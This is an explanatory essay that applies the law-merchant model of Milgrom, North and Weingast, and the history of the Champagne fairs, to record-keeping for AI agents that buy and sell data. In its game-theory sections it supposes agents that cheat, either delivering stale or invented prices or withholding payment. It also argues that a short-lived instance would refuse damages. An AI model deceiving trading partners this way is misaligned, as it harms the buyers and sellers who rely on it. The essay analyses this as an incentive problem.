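# Record-keeping institutions, from the medieval law merchant onward, as precedents for AI interaction logs

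## Why do partners who meet only once need a shared record?

A record-keeping institution collects information about how people behaved in past dealings and passes it to those about to deal with them. Credit bureaus do this for lenders, trade associations for their members, and rating systems for buyers and sellers on online marketplaces. Merchants in medieval Europe traded over long distances when no state could enforce a judgment against a man who had left town. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) proposed a much-discussed model in which a record-keeper makes it possible for these merchants to trust strangers. Programs built on AI models have now begun to buy and sell on people's behalf, and they often have no past dealings with one another either, so the older institutions are worth studying as precedents.

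Suppose an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little supervision) needs a dataset of market prices and finds a second agent that sells one. The two agree on a price and exchange the money for the file, and then both programs shut down.

Such sales are already possible. *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A server answers a request for data with a price, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server checks the payment and releases the data. In one example, a trading program buys stock-market data at two cents a request. The seller can also be an agent. Base's developer documentation page *x402 payments* explains how to have an agent set up a paid source of market data at one cent a request. *Agentic Payments*, a similar page from the internet infrastructure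 company Cloudflare, last updated in August 2026, covers agents that pay.

Both sides of the sale can cheat. The seller can deliver stale or invented prices, and the buyer can take the file and withhold the money. (Under x402 payment comes first and nobody can reverse it. That leaves the buyer less room to cheat, though it might still resell data it had promised to keep to itself, and it leaves the seller more.)

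### One sale, and many sales between the same two parties

Economists model this kind of dealing as a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Each agent gets 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. If one agent cheats an honest partner, the cheater gets 1 + g, where g is the extra gain from cheating, and the partner gets −l, where l is the victim's loss. The table gives the payoff to the agent named in the left column.

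| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | 1 | −l |
| **Agent cheats** | 1 + g | 0 |

Both g and l are greater than zero, and g is less than 1 + l, so two honest agents create more value between them than a cheat and a victim do. Wolitzky's (2022) survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, uses this notation; Milgrom and colleagues write 1 + g as alpha and l as beta. They concede that the game is too simple to represent even simple contracts, and chose it because theorists know its outcome without institutions so well.

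Suppose g = 1 and l = 1.5. Someone who cheats an honest partner then gains 2 instead of 1, and the partner loses 1.5. For a cheated buyer, that loss might be the price of the file plus the harm from acting on bad data.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. If the two agents deal once and nothing follows, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat. An agent that cheats gets 2 instead of 1 if its partner is honest, and 0 instead of −1.5 if its partner cheats. The equilibrium is also strict, meaning that an agent that departs from it alone always does worse, in this case by 1.5. Each agent ends with 0, when each would have had 1 if both had been honest.

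Two parties' incentives change if they expect to deal with each other again. The size of the change depends on the continuation factor, delta, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to its next dealing relative to the present one. Delta is close to 1 for a party that trades often and 0 for one that trades only once. A gain of 1 in every future dealing is worth delta/(1 − delta) today.

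Suppose each party is honest until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. A party that cheats gains g now and loses 1 in every later dealing. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if g is at most delta/(1 − delta), or equivalently if delta is at least g/(1 + g). With g = 1, the threshold for delta is 0.5. Gentler strategies, such as tit for tat, in which each party copies the other's last move, also work if delta is close enough to 1. All these strategies deter cheating by putting the gains from later dealings at risk.

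### A community with changing partners

The bond need not belong to any particular pair of traders. Milgrom and colleagues consider a community in which traders change partners and may never meet again, but each knows the relevant past of its current partner. Under their strategy, adjusted tit for tat, every trader starts out honest and stays honest unless it followed the strategy in its last dealing and its new partner did not, in which case it cheats that partner. A trader that breaks this rule by cheating must therefore deal honestly with its next partner and let that partner cheat it, even though the partner had nothing to do with the offence. After that one bad dealing, the offence no longer counts against it.

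The new partner has two reasons to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing means cheating someone who is playing honestly, which earns 1 + g. Milgrom and colleagues give a second reason, which also applies when punishing means taking a loss, such as boycotting a supplier with good wares. A trader that fails to punish has broken the rule, so its next partner will punish it.

Their Theorem 1 establishes that adjusted tit for tat is an equilibrium, whatever rule decides who meets whom, if delta is at least the larger of l/(1 + l) and g/(1 + l). Each fraction answers a different temptation:

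- A trader with a clean slate can cheat and gain g now. In its next dealing it will get −l where it would have had 1, a loss of 1 + l, which it weighs by delta. It stays honest if g is at most delta × (1 + l).
- A trader that has just cheated can refuse its punishment. By cheating back it gets 0 instead of −l and so saves l, but it has broken the rule again and faces the same loss of 1 + l next time. It submits if l is at most delta × (1 + l).

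With g = 1 and l = 1.5, the first condition requires a delta of at least 0.4 and the second a delta of at least 0.6, so the strategy is an equilibrium only if delta is at least 0.6. In this example, getting an offender to accept its punishment is harder than deterring a trader with a clean record from cheating. At a delta of 0.5, a trader with a clean record would not cheat if it expected to be punished and to accept the punishment. But an offender would not accept it, so the strategy is no longer an equilibrium.

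The fixed pair needed a delta of only 0.5 because it punished for ever, whereas adjusted tit for tat forgives after one dealing. Changing partners does not cause the difference. Wolitzky makes the general point that, if everyone observes everything, the delta needed for honesty need not rise with the number of players. But that condition becomes harder to believe as the group grows.

### The same community without news

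Milgrom and colleagues next remove the information, so that each trader knows only their own experience. They borrow a matching rule from the economist Robert Townsend, who pictured two infinitely long lines of traders moving past each other in opposite directions. Each trader deals once with each person they pass. No two traders meet twice, and nothing a trader does can affect, even indirectly, anyone they meet later.

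On this "turnpike", a trader's conduct today has no effect on how anyone treats it tomorrow, so each dealing is in effect a one-shot game. It follows that in every equilibrium, every trader cheats at every opportunity (Theorem 2). Even traders with a delta of 0.99, who care a great deal about their future dealings, cannot protect those dealings by being honest today.

The argument for Theorem 1 doesn't require two traders to meet twice, so it also applies to the turnpike. If each trader knows the relevant facts about the current partner, then with g = 1 and l = 1.5 honesty is an equilibrium at any delta of 0.6 or more. Without those facts it is not an equilibrium, even though the traders, payoffs and meetings are the same. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the merchants' problem was the cost of producing and spreading information, not the rarity of meetings between any two of them.

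News of cheating might travel without anybody reporting it if each trader is honest until somebody cheats it, and then cheats everyone it meets. The cheating spreads from trader to trader, and in a finite community it eventually reaches the one that began it. The economist Michihiro Kandori proved that, for any fixed number of traders, this threat can keep everyone honest if delta is high enough. The turnpike excludes this threat by construction. Elsewhere, as Milgrom and colleagues note, Kandori himself called the arrangement "brittle", because even minor disturbances lead to a breakdown of honest trade.

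Later results are less favourable to cooperation. In one that Wolitzky reports from his work with Takuo Sugaya, each trader has some small, fixed chance of being a type that always cheats. In a large enough anonymous population, every equilibrium then yields an average payoff close to that of mutual cheating, however high delta is. The outcome is much the same if traders can recognise one another but any given pair meets only rarely. A trader learns one thing about one other trader at each meeting, and by the time it has learned enough about everyone, the rewards and punishments are too far in the future to matter.

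Human subjects cooperate somewhat more than the theory predicts. Camera and Casari ran laboratory economies in which strangers interacted indefinitely, and found that cooperation could survive even when the subjects were anonymous. Some institutions for monitoring and punishment raised it significantly. The experiment is a reason not to read Theorem 2 as a forecast of what people will do, but its results agree with the theory that information increases cooperation.

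Wolitzky sees essentially two routes to cooperation in very large populations. Either the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, or players can consult a central source of information about their current partner. The two agents in the dataset sale meet only once, so only the second route is open to them. It requires a record, meaning whatever part or summary of past dealings a partner can consult before dealing, and a record-keeper, meaning the person, body or system that stores the record and answers queries about it. The record can be small. Milgrom and colleagues observe that a trader following adjusted tit for tat needs to know only its own history and whether its partner defected in the previous period. They went on to model a record-keeper, the law merchant, who charges traders for roughly this kind of information.

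### How an AI instance differs from a one-time trader

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, which may end with its task and keep no memory of it. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists the lack of persistent memory and the ability to run as several instances at once among the ways Claude differs from a human. Two instances that meet over a dataset are therefore in much the same position as two traders on the turnpike, with no experience of each other to go on.

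A trader on the turnpike has a next dealing, but an instance may not. If the seller's instance ends with the sale, its delta is 0 and neither condition of Theorem 1 can hold. The instance would lose nothing even if the whole market learned that it had cheated. But the person or firm that runs the agent and keeps the money is still there the next day. A record can therefore deter cheating only if its entries count against a lasting identity, the record holder, which may be a merchant, a firm, an operator (the business that deploys the agent) or an agent's credential.

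Finding a suitable holder takes some work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that counterparties could require an ID before interacting, and warns that an internet address may not reliably identify an instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) says user accounts are also too coarse, since they separate only the activities of different users. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out that whoever controls an agent may be able to abandon its identity after misconduct and create another at relatively low cost.

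A merchant strikes one bargain at a time, while a seller of datasets might run a thousand instances in the same minute. This need not make honesty harder if every sale counts against one record holder. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Bernheim and Whinston (1990) about firms that meet in several markets at once. When the markets are identical, the payoffs add up and everyone observes everything, the number of markets does not affect the condition for cooperation, because the gain from cheating in all of them and the punishment in all of them grow together. The same reasoning covers a thousand instances, as long as the holder expects about as much business later as it has now. It does not cover a holder that makes 1,000 sales today and expects ten tomorrow. With g = 1 and l = 1.5, cheating every buyer today brings that holder an extra 1,000, while one round of punishment lowers its payoff by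 at most 25.

Copies of one model are also likely to behave alike, so more future dealings may be at stake than those of a single instance. Anthropic argues that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it interacts with so many people, and one dishonest act can damage later trust in it. It also argues that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. On this view, an instance's only encounter can still affect the model's many later ones. But this is a developer's account of how it wants its model to reason, chiefly about honesty towards people, and is not evidence of how two instances will treat each other over a dataset.

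Agents have one clear advantage over the merchants, which is that their dealings are easier to record. A long-distance trader could not see for himself whether two others had kept their promises, and keeping a large community fully informed would have been far too expensive. Agents exchange digital messages, which an operator or a third party can copy as they pass and store as an interaction log, an account of what AI agents did in their dealings with one another. Under x402, the buyer's signed message already contains the amount, the time and the details of the request. Reppel and colleagues put the network's charge for a payment at less than a hundredth of a cent.

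That figure comes from the protocol's own developers, and it covers the easy part. The signed message proves that the buyer paid but doesn't show whether the prices in the file were correct. An operator can store the file in the log too, but somebody must still compare it with what the seller promised before anyone can record a verdict against the seller.

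## How did Milgrom, North and Weingast's record-keeper make honesty pay?

The record-keeper in the 1990 model is a single official, the law merchant, whom every trader can reach. He stores past judgments, answers questions about them and settles disputes, but he has no police and cannot seize anybody's goods. ("Law merchant" is also the usual name for the commercial rules of medieval traders. Here it always means the official.)

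The traders are again those of the turnpike. Somebody has to gather the information they lack, check it and act on it. Milgrom and colleagues list five things that traders must find worthwhile, even though each may require some sacrifice: dealing honestly, refusing to trade with cheats, finding out who the cheats are, bringing evidence when somebody cheats them, and paying damages when they lose a case.

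Getting traders to check a partner's past is a separate problem. Checking helps deter cheating throughout the community, but the trader who checks bears the whole cost, and no later partner will know whether it did so. Victims have a similar problem, because they have already lost their money and would have to spend more to complain.

### The six steps of a dealing

Every dealing in the model has six steps. The costs Q and C and the damages J are in the same units as the payoffs, where 1 is a trader's gain from one honest exchange.

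| Step | What can happen | What the strategy prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Query** | A trader may pay Q to ask whether its partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the answer was. | Query if your own record is clean, and otherwise don't. |
| **2. Trade** | The two play the prisoner's dilemma. | Be honest if both queried and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise cheat. |
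| **3. Appeal** | A trader that queried may pay C to accuse its partner of cheating. | Appeal if both queried and only your partner cheated. |
| **4. Judgment** | The law merchant awards J to an honest trader whose partner cheated, and nothing in any other case. | No choice to make. |
| **5. Payment** | The loser pays, at a cost to itself of f(J), or refuses at no cost. | Pay, unless you already have another judgment outstanding. |
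| **6. Entry** | The law merchant enters any unpaid judgment in his permanent record. | No choice to make. |

If both traders cheat, both get 0, and Milgrom and colleagues interpret this outcome as a refusal to trade. This explains why even an honest trader is instructed to cheat in the second step.

The function f allows for value lost when the payer compensates the victim. A merchant whose wealth is in land may have to give up far more than J to pay J in money. The model therefore assumes that the payer's cost, f(J), is never less than J and always rises with J.

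A trader with a clean record earns 1 − Q in each dealing. A trader with an unpaid judgment earns 0, because everyone they meet from then on will refuse to trade with them, which is the only sanction the law merchant has.

### When each step is worth taking

Theorem 3 establishes that these strategies are an equilibrium if and only if

(1 − Q) × delta/(1 − delta) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[g, f(C)]

The left-hand side is what future trade is worth today to a trader with a clean record. The right-hand side is the larger of the gain from cheating an honest partner and the cost to a payer of handing over a sum equal to C.

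Milgrom and colleagues prove the theorem by checking one departure from the strategy at a time, assuming the trader returns to the strategy afterwards. This is enough because if no single departure is profitable, no series of departures is either. They start with the last decision and work backwards, because what a trader does at each step depends on what the trader expects to follow.

The last decision is whether to pay a judgment. Paying costs the trader f(J) now but keeps the record clean, so the trader earns 1 − Q in every later dealing instead of the 0 that follows a refusal. The trader therefore pays if f(J) is at most the present value of those later earnings, (1 − Q) × delta/(1 − delta), which gives the left half of the condition.

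One step earlier, the victim decides whether to appeal. Appealing costs C, and the victim expects the offender to pay J, so the victim appeals if J ≥ C. Because f is increasing, this is equivalent to f(J) ≥ f(C), which can be compared with the other terms.

Now take two traders with clean records who have both queried. A trader that is honest gets 1 − Q. If it cheats, it gets 1 + g − Q, loses the appeal and pays f(J). Honesty is at least as good if f(J) ≥ g. Together with the victim's condition, this gives the right half. (If the strategy tells a trader to cheat, it has no reason to disobey. Cheating pays more at once, and in that situation nothing it does affects its future.)

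The remaining decision is whether to query. A trader that skips the query saves Q, but its partner sees this and refuses to trade, so the trader gets 0 instead of 1 − Q. Querying is therefore worthwhile if Q is no more than 1. The theorem's condition already ensures this, because g is positive, so the left-hand side must be positive too, which requires Q to be less than 1.

### Damages with a floor and a ceiling

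The dataset sale illustrates the two limits on damages. Suppose the temptation rises to g = 2 while the victim's loss stays at l = 1.5. A query costs 0.01, an appeal costs 0.5, and delta is 0.8. The parties pay in digital money that loses nothing in transfer, so f(J) = J. Future trade is then worth 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 to a trader with a clean record, and any damages between 2 and 3.96 will work.

If the damages are only 1, cheating is profitable even though the buyer appeals and the seller pays. The seller takes 3, pays 1 and keeps 2, which is more than the 1 it would have earned honestly.

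Damages of 5 are too high to deter cheating, because the seller would refuse to pay more than its future trade is worth, which is 3.96. Losing that trade would be enough to deter a seller that gains 2 by cheating, but the seller loses it only if the law merchant records the unpaid judgment, and there is no judgment to record unless the buyer appeals. A buyer that expects no payment will not spend 0.5 on an appeal, so the seller can cheat and keep a clean record.

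With damages of 3, the cheated buyer ends up with 0.99 after all its costs, exactly what it would have earned from an honest sale, and the seller ends up with −0.01. Deterrence does not require full compensation, and the victim's loss l does not appear in Theorem 3. Damages of 2 would be just enough to keep the seller honest, but a buyer that was cheated anyway would end up with −0.01.

*Can intermediaries assure contracts?* (Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer, 2020) compared fines with records of cheating in a laboratory experiment. Its 240 subjects met changing partners over 50 rounds and could refuse any trade. Mutual honesty earned each partner 10 tokens, and cheating an honest partner earned 20. Subjects could sign up with an intermediary. In some sessions it showed partners a score of its customers' recent cheating, and in others it fined customers who cheated. Without an intermediary, subjects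 who traded were honest about 16% of the time. The score raised this to between 31% and 34%. A fine of 10 tokens, equal to the gain from cheating an honest partner, raised it to 61%, and a fine of 20 tokens raised it to 80%.

The experiment doesn't test Theorem 3. It ran for a fixed number of rounds, so the theory predicted that the score would fail. Customers also had to pay the fine, while the law merchant's defendants can refuse. The experiment does suggest that designers should be cautious about relying on a bad score with no payment attached.

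### What the system costs when it works

If the condition in Theorem 3 holds, each trader's average payoff per dealing is 1 − Q, because everyone pays Q to query. Everyone is also honest, so nobody appeals or pays damages, and nobody incurs C or the loss on transfers. These two costs matter only because they determine whether the threat of an appeal is believable. If appeals are too expensive, traders know that victims will not bring them.

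Milgrom and colleagues argue that any system that relies on traders knowing their partners' pasts must bear some cost like the query fee, Q. Without a central record, a trader would have to find out who their partner had dealt with before, then track that person down and ask. A cheaper, less accurate source might be good enough where the temptation to cheat is small and future trade is valuable. They also point out that a state able to seize property could save its merchants the fee, since nobody would need to know a partner's past, but it would have to pay for courts and enforcement out of taxes.

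The 1990 paper gives three illustrative sets of numbers for which the system works. They are not estimates of what medieval merchants paid. In all three, half of what a payer hands over is lost on the way, so f(x) = 2x. The last three columns below follow from the formula.

| Query cost Q | Appeal cost C | Gain from cheating g | Delta | Value of future trade | Cost to payer f(J) | Victim receives J |
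|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

(The 0.67 and 0.33 are rounded from two thirds and one third.) In the first row, future trade is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, the gain from cheating is 1, and f(C) is 2 × 0.5 = 1. All the terms of Theorem 3 are therefore equal, as they are in the other two rows. In these limiting cases, the trader is indifferent between honesty and cheating. A lower cost, a smaller temptation or a higher delta would give the trader a reason to be honest.

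The original table has a column labelled J, for the penalty or judgment, with the values 1, 2 and 6. These are actually values of f(J), the cost to the payer, and the victim receives only half as much. If the victim in the first row received 1, the offender would have to pay 2. The offender's future trade is worth only 1, so it would refuse, and the system would fail. With the correct figures, the victim receives exactly C, the cost of the appeal.

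In the third row, a cheat earns seven times as much as an honest trader, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, and an appeal costs three times that profit. Honesty is still an equilibrium if delta is at least 0.9.

### Prices for the dataset sale

If the cost of an appeal is negligible, Theorem 3 reduces to the condition that delta be at least g/(g + 1 − Q). With g = 2 and Q = 0.01, this minimum is 2/2.99, or about 0.67, so the seller must expect future business worth about two honest sales today.

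Under the record-keeper's system, a trader who leaves a judgment unpaid is shut out for good. This system needs almost the same discount factor, delta, as a fixed pair of traders who punish cheating forever, so a record that costs 1% of the profit on each sale lets strangers trade on nearly the terms of permanent partners. Adjusted tit for tat punishes cheating more mildly and would need a delta of 0.8 here even if information were free.

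The query fee, Q, has to stay small relative to each side's gain from an honest sale. At Q = 0.5 the minimum delta rises to 0.8, and at Q = 0.9 to about 0.95. If each side gains one cent from an honest sale of market data, Q = 0.01 means a fee of a hundredth of a cent. The developers of x402 put the network's charge for a single payment slightly below that. A record-keeper that collected its fee query by query would keep almost nothing after that charge, so it would probably have to bill in bulk.

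The cost of an appeal is harder to keep down. At a delta of 0.67, future trade is worth about two cents, so an appeal can cost no more than that. A program that compares the delivered file with published prices might be cheap enough, but a human expert would not. If settling a dispute costs one dollar, the damages must also be at least a dollar, or the buyer will not appeal. A seller will pay a dollar to keep its record clean only if its delta is about 0.99 or more. For very small sales, then, the cost of an appeal can matter far more than the temptation to cheat.

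No record helps when delta, the weight a trader puts on future payoffs, is 0, however cheap the queries are. This is the case for an AI instance that ends with the sale and has no lasting record holder behind it. The instance would refuse to pay damages of any size, and the buyer would foresee this and not appeal.

### Why anyone reads the record or adds to it

The law merchant's record contains only unpaid judgments. A trader who cheats and pays the judgment at once leaves no entry, so a partner who queries the record learns nothing about the incident. One unpaid judgment also counts the same as ten, so a one-word answer to each query would be enough.

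Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, contrasts this system with a blockchain, a shared ledger on which anyone can look up every past transaction. He considers that much information unnecessary for keeping traders honest. A trading partner might find a richer entry useful, but the model does not need one to explain why traders stay honest.

Almendares also highlights the option of paying a judgment to escape the sanction. In equilibrium nobody uses it, because nobody cheats. He asks more generally when people should be allowed a clean slate and what they should have to do to earn it. In the model, an offender has only one chance to pay, in the dealing where it cheated, and after that the entry is permanent.

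With so little in the record, the remaining problem is getting traders to consult it. Milgrom and colleagues solve this by allowing a trader to appeal only if it has queried the record. The trader pays the query fee, Q, to protect itself, and also learns whether it should refuse to trade. The rule works because the partner can see whether the trader has queried. A partner who sees no query knows that the trader cannot appeal, and so can cheat without penalty. The fee also gives the law merchant an income in years when nobody brings a dispute.

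Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, ran an experiment in which reading the record carried no such reward. One player could invest money with another, who could then keep all of it or return a share. In one version, investors could pay a small fee to see how the other player had behaved in earlier rounds, but the other player never learned whether they had looked. On average, about a quarter of investors paid. The law merchant's rule is meant to prevent this kind of free-riding. Even so, investors trusted more, and their partners returned money more often, than when no history was available. The possibility that an investor might look improved behaviour even though most did not. A record-keeper may therefore not need every trader to query, although the strategy in Theorem 3 requires it.

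Even small fees discourage people. In Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer's experiment, about 60% of subjects signed up with the intermediary that published scores when it was free, and 41% did when it charged half a token, 5% of the profit from an honest trade. The fee was for having their own conduct recorded and shown to others, not for reading about a partner, so the figures are only a rough guide to demand for queries.

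Victims also need a reason to report, and in the model damages give them one. Nesterov studied truthful reporting of partners' past choices in prisoner's dilemma experiments with changing partners at the University of York in 2018, and found that subjects rarely reported when it cost them something. A record that depends on unpaid complaints is therefore likely to miss many offences. The law merchant's victims have more reason to report, because the appeal that informs the record-keeper also brings them at least as much as it costs.

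### Assumptions behind the result

Theorem 3 shows that honest trade can sustain itself, but not that it will get started. If all traders cheat, make no queries and refuse to pay judgments, a single trader gains nothing by behaving differently. A trader who queried would pay Q to learn about a partner who was going to cheat anyway, and any damages awarded would go unpaid. There may therefore be no honest trade even with the same law merchant and the same fees. The model does not explain how a community moves from one equilibrium to the other.

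In the model, the law merchant also always reaches the right verdict. This rules out two problems that any real system would face: false accusations, which would cost the accuser C and bring in nothing, and verdicts against honest traders. In the dataset sale, he would have to check the prices in the file and also find out whether any mistakes were the seller's fault and whether the buyer was complaining about the file it had actually received. If he had to charge more for this, C would rise, and with it the minimum delta. Milgrom and colleagues relax the assumption that he is honest, and show that the system can survive one form of extortion by him.

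The model also assumes that traders make no mistakes. If honest traders sometimes delivered bad goods by accident, disputes would arise even when everyone followed the strategy. Appeals and payments would then take place, and the average payoff would fall below 1 − Q. *Reputation in a World of Errors and Corruption*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, adds several kinds of error to the model. Cooperation survives, but over a smaller range of costs, temptations and continuation factors. The system is especially sensitive to false entries that stay on the record permanently, and the dissertation proposes a procedure for correcting them. The original model has no such procedure and doesn't need one, because its judge is infallible.

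Finally, the model has only one law merchant, and every trader uses him. Milgrom and colleagues say that not fully accounting for trade outside a single centre is a weakness of the model. A merchant could briefly visit a small fair, cheat somebody, and return to a larger fair where he could still trade. The threat of exclusion would deter him only if news of the judgment reached the larger fair before he did. An agent that sells data on several marketplaces, each with its own record-keeper, would have the same opportunity.

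## Did medieval record-keepers work that way?

Milgrom and colleagues modelled their law merchant partly on the Champagne fairs, the main meeting place for European long-distance trade in the thirteenth century. Four towns in the county of Champagne held six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, so merchants could find a market there almost all year round. Flemish and French traders sold cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals sold spices and luxuries.

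According to the 1990 paper, merchants of this period had no state to enforce their contracts, so they developed their own legal code. By the end of the eleventh century, it governed most commercial transactions in Europe. Judges chosen from among the merchants applied the code and relied on ostracism to make traders pay.

Milgrom and colleagues qualify this account. They say their model is stylised and does not describe a particular place or date. They allow that the judge might be a local official, and that the lord of Champagne or his agents could have appointed judges and registered and taxed transactions. They also concede that merchants at the fairs did not have to query anyone before a deal. They say the fairs instead admitted only merchants in good standing, so a merchant could presume that anyone he met there had paid any judgments against him. A merchant caught cheating at the fair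 went to jail.

A check at the gate could replace the query in the model, which would remove the problem of getting each trader to look up his partner. The jail is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a defendant who refuses to pay loses only future trade. Milgrom and colleagues answer that the jail was useless once the fair had ended. Nobody at the fair could then seize a merchant or his goods for delivering poor cloth or failing to make a promised later delivery, so the only threat left was exclusion.

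### Who ran the courts

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the published documents and older histories of the fairs and concluded that public authorities enforced the contracts. Until 1285 the counts of Champagne governed the county almost independently of the king of France. The fairs brought them a large income, so they had good reason to make foreign merchants feel safe. Several kinds of court served the fairs:

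| Court | Who stood behind it | What it did for merchants |
|---|---|---|
| **High court (Jours de Troyes)** | The count | Tried important cases and heard appeals. After 1285 a royal court in Paris stood above it. |
| **Bailiffs and provosts** | The count | Bailiffs heard cases involving foreign merchants. Provosts sat in a temporary wooden lodge at each fair. |
| **Fair-wardens** | The count, and after 1285 the king | Held court throughout each fair, registered contracts and heard creditors' complaints. |
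| **Town courts** | The towns, under privileges from the count | Offered foreign merchants an alternative to the count's courts. |
| **Church courts** | Local religious houses, under charters from the count | Had jurisdiction on certain days, such as the three days of cloth sales at Lagny. |

The fair-wardens come closest to the law merchant of the model. They are first recorded in 1174. By the 1220s they were holding a court where merchants could register contracts, and by 1247 they had an official seal for them. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. In the 1270s they claimed a mandate to make merchants everywhere keep the contracts they had made at the fairs. There is also some evidence that a creditor needed only to present an unpaid bond for the court to arrest the debtor at once and sell his goods.

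The count appointed the wardens, so they were not private judges. A merchant who disliked their verdict could appeal to a higher court. In 1306, for example, a Genoese trader took his case to the royal court in Paris after the wardens had dismissed his claim against another Italian.

The wardens also kept a different kind of record. The model's law merchant records unpaid judgments, whereas the wardens put their seal on a debt when the two parties created it and still agreed about its terms. The sealed document made the creditor's claim easier to prove, which in the model's terms lowered C, the cost of an appeal, but it gave a stranger no information about the debtor's honesty. Edwards and Ogilvie describe nothing in the courts like a list of unpaid judgments that a merchant could consult before a deal.

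Even the sealed contracts covered only part of the trade. Merchants sold a great deal of cloth on short-term credit, and they recorded these debts with a moneychanger or notary or agreed to them in front of witnesses. The wardens heard disputes over them too. Until about 1260, contracts carried a church court's seal more often than the wardens'.

Merchants could often choose between courts. In 1278 a Florentine went to the mayor's court in Provins to declare that he and his associates had received payment of a debt from the fair. A priory's court in the same town was known for quick judgments and low fees, and it was so busy that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day of its annual term. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave each court a reason to be impartial. Foreigners used the courts voluntarily, which is good evidence that they found them useful, but it doesn't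 show how they would have managed without them.

Edwards and Ogilvie's evidence about who appointed the wardens refutes the claim that the fairs relied on private judges. It is a weaker objection to the model, which works just as well if the judge is an official. The wardens' powers of arrest and seizure are a stronger objection, because the model was meant to explain how a judge without such powers could make merchants pay.

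### Debtors who had left the fair

The 1990 paper's argument is mainly about merchants beyond the judge's reach, and the evidence on them is more mixed. After 1260, if a debtor had left Champagne, the creditor could ask the wardens to write to the authorities wherever the debtor was, asking them to seize his goods or send him back. If at least three letters had failed, the wardens could threaten a fair-ban, which excluded all merchants under that jurisdiction from future fairs and made their goods and persons liable for the debt.

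Exclusion from trade is also the law merchant's sanction. But in Champagne, public officials imposed it, the other side could appeal, and many of the people excluded had never cheated anyone.

The procedure was slow. The authorities in London put the wardens off for seven years, and those in Florence for four. The Florentines once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Traders from Cahors evaded a ban and came to the fairs in 1264, and in 1302 the bishop of Paris paid several firms a modest sum to have a ban on his subjects lifted. But creditors kept paying the wardens to write letters, so they must have expected the letters to work sometimes.

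The Cahors case also casts doubt on the idea that the fairs turned away merchants with unpaid judgments. Milgrom and colleagues cite no source for this practice. Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of fair-bans before 1260. One was a guarantee for a loan to the countess of Flanders, and the other was a threat made after some Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs. Neither concerned an ordinary contract between merchants. By then the fairs had dominated European trade for about eighty years, apparently without formally excluding merchants who failed to pay.

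Edwards and Ogilvie offer a possible reason merchants paid during those years. The courts could force a debtor to pay whenever he was in Champagne, so he could escape only by staying away for good and losing access to the most important market in Europe. If that loss outweighed the gain from absconding, he had a reason to pay.

As in Theorem 3, the value of future trade gives the debtor a reason to pay. But here he would lose that trade because a court would arrest him if he came back, so other merchants would not need to know his past or boycott him. Edwards and Ogilvie present this as a possible answer but have no direct evidence that debtors reasoned this way.

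Their other main argument rests on the decline of the fairs. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285. In 1291 it arrested Italian merchants and made them pay to keep trading, and in January 1297 its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods to benefit the treasury. Taxes on five of the fairs yielded 8,383 livres in 1296, 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 in about 1310.

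Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of their rulers. The figures are strong evidence that merchants need a ruler who leaves their property alone, but weaker evidence about how merchants enforced contracts. Confiscation on this scale would also have driven merchants away from a fair that relied entirely on reputation to enforce contracts.

### A law made by merchants?

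Legal historians separately dispute the idea that medieval merchants shared a body of law. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, breaks the idea into three claims: that this law was the same everywhere, was independent of other legal and political authorities, and grew out of custom. He reports that archival research has produced virtually no evidence of a universal customary law, despite at least 120 years of intermittent debate.

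The historians' evidence comes largely from the records of English fair courts, including one at St Ives in Huntingdonshire. The Ames Foundation's *A Glimpse at the Local Courts* (2018), an outline for law students, traces the St Ives court's authority to a charter of 1110 in favour of the abbot of Ramsey. The court's judges did not owe their position to the merchants, and it also heard cases unrelated to trade. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (Sachs, 2012) describes such courts as local tribunals of general jurisdiction with formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. Merchants often sued in them.

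*The Medieval Law Merchant* (Kadens, 2015) examines what people meant by "law merchant." As far as anyone knows, the term first appeared in the late thirteenth century, and only in England. It usually referred to the ways in which these courts' procedures differed from the common law. Merchants had long enjoyed procedural privileges such as faster hearings and the right to offer account books as proof. In the fair courts, local people could use the same procedures as major international traders.

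The court rolls contain only a few cases in which judges asked merchants about the substance of a commercial rule, such as whether an agent could sue in place of the merchant he worked for. Many of the supposed merchant rules varied from place to place even within England. A royal charter of 1303 told officials to do speedy justice "according to the Law Merchant", but it also told them to settle contract disputes by the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made the contract.

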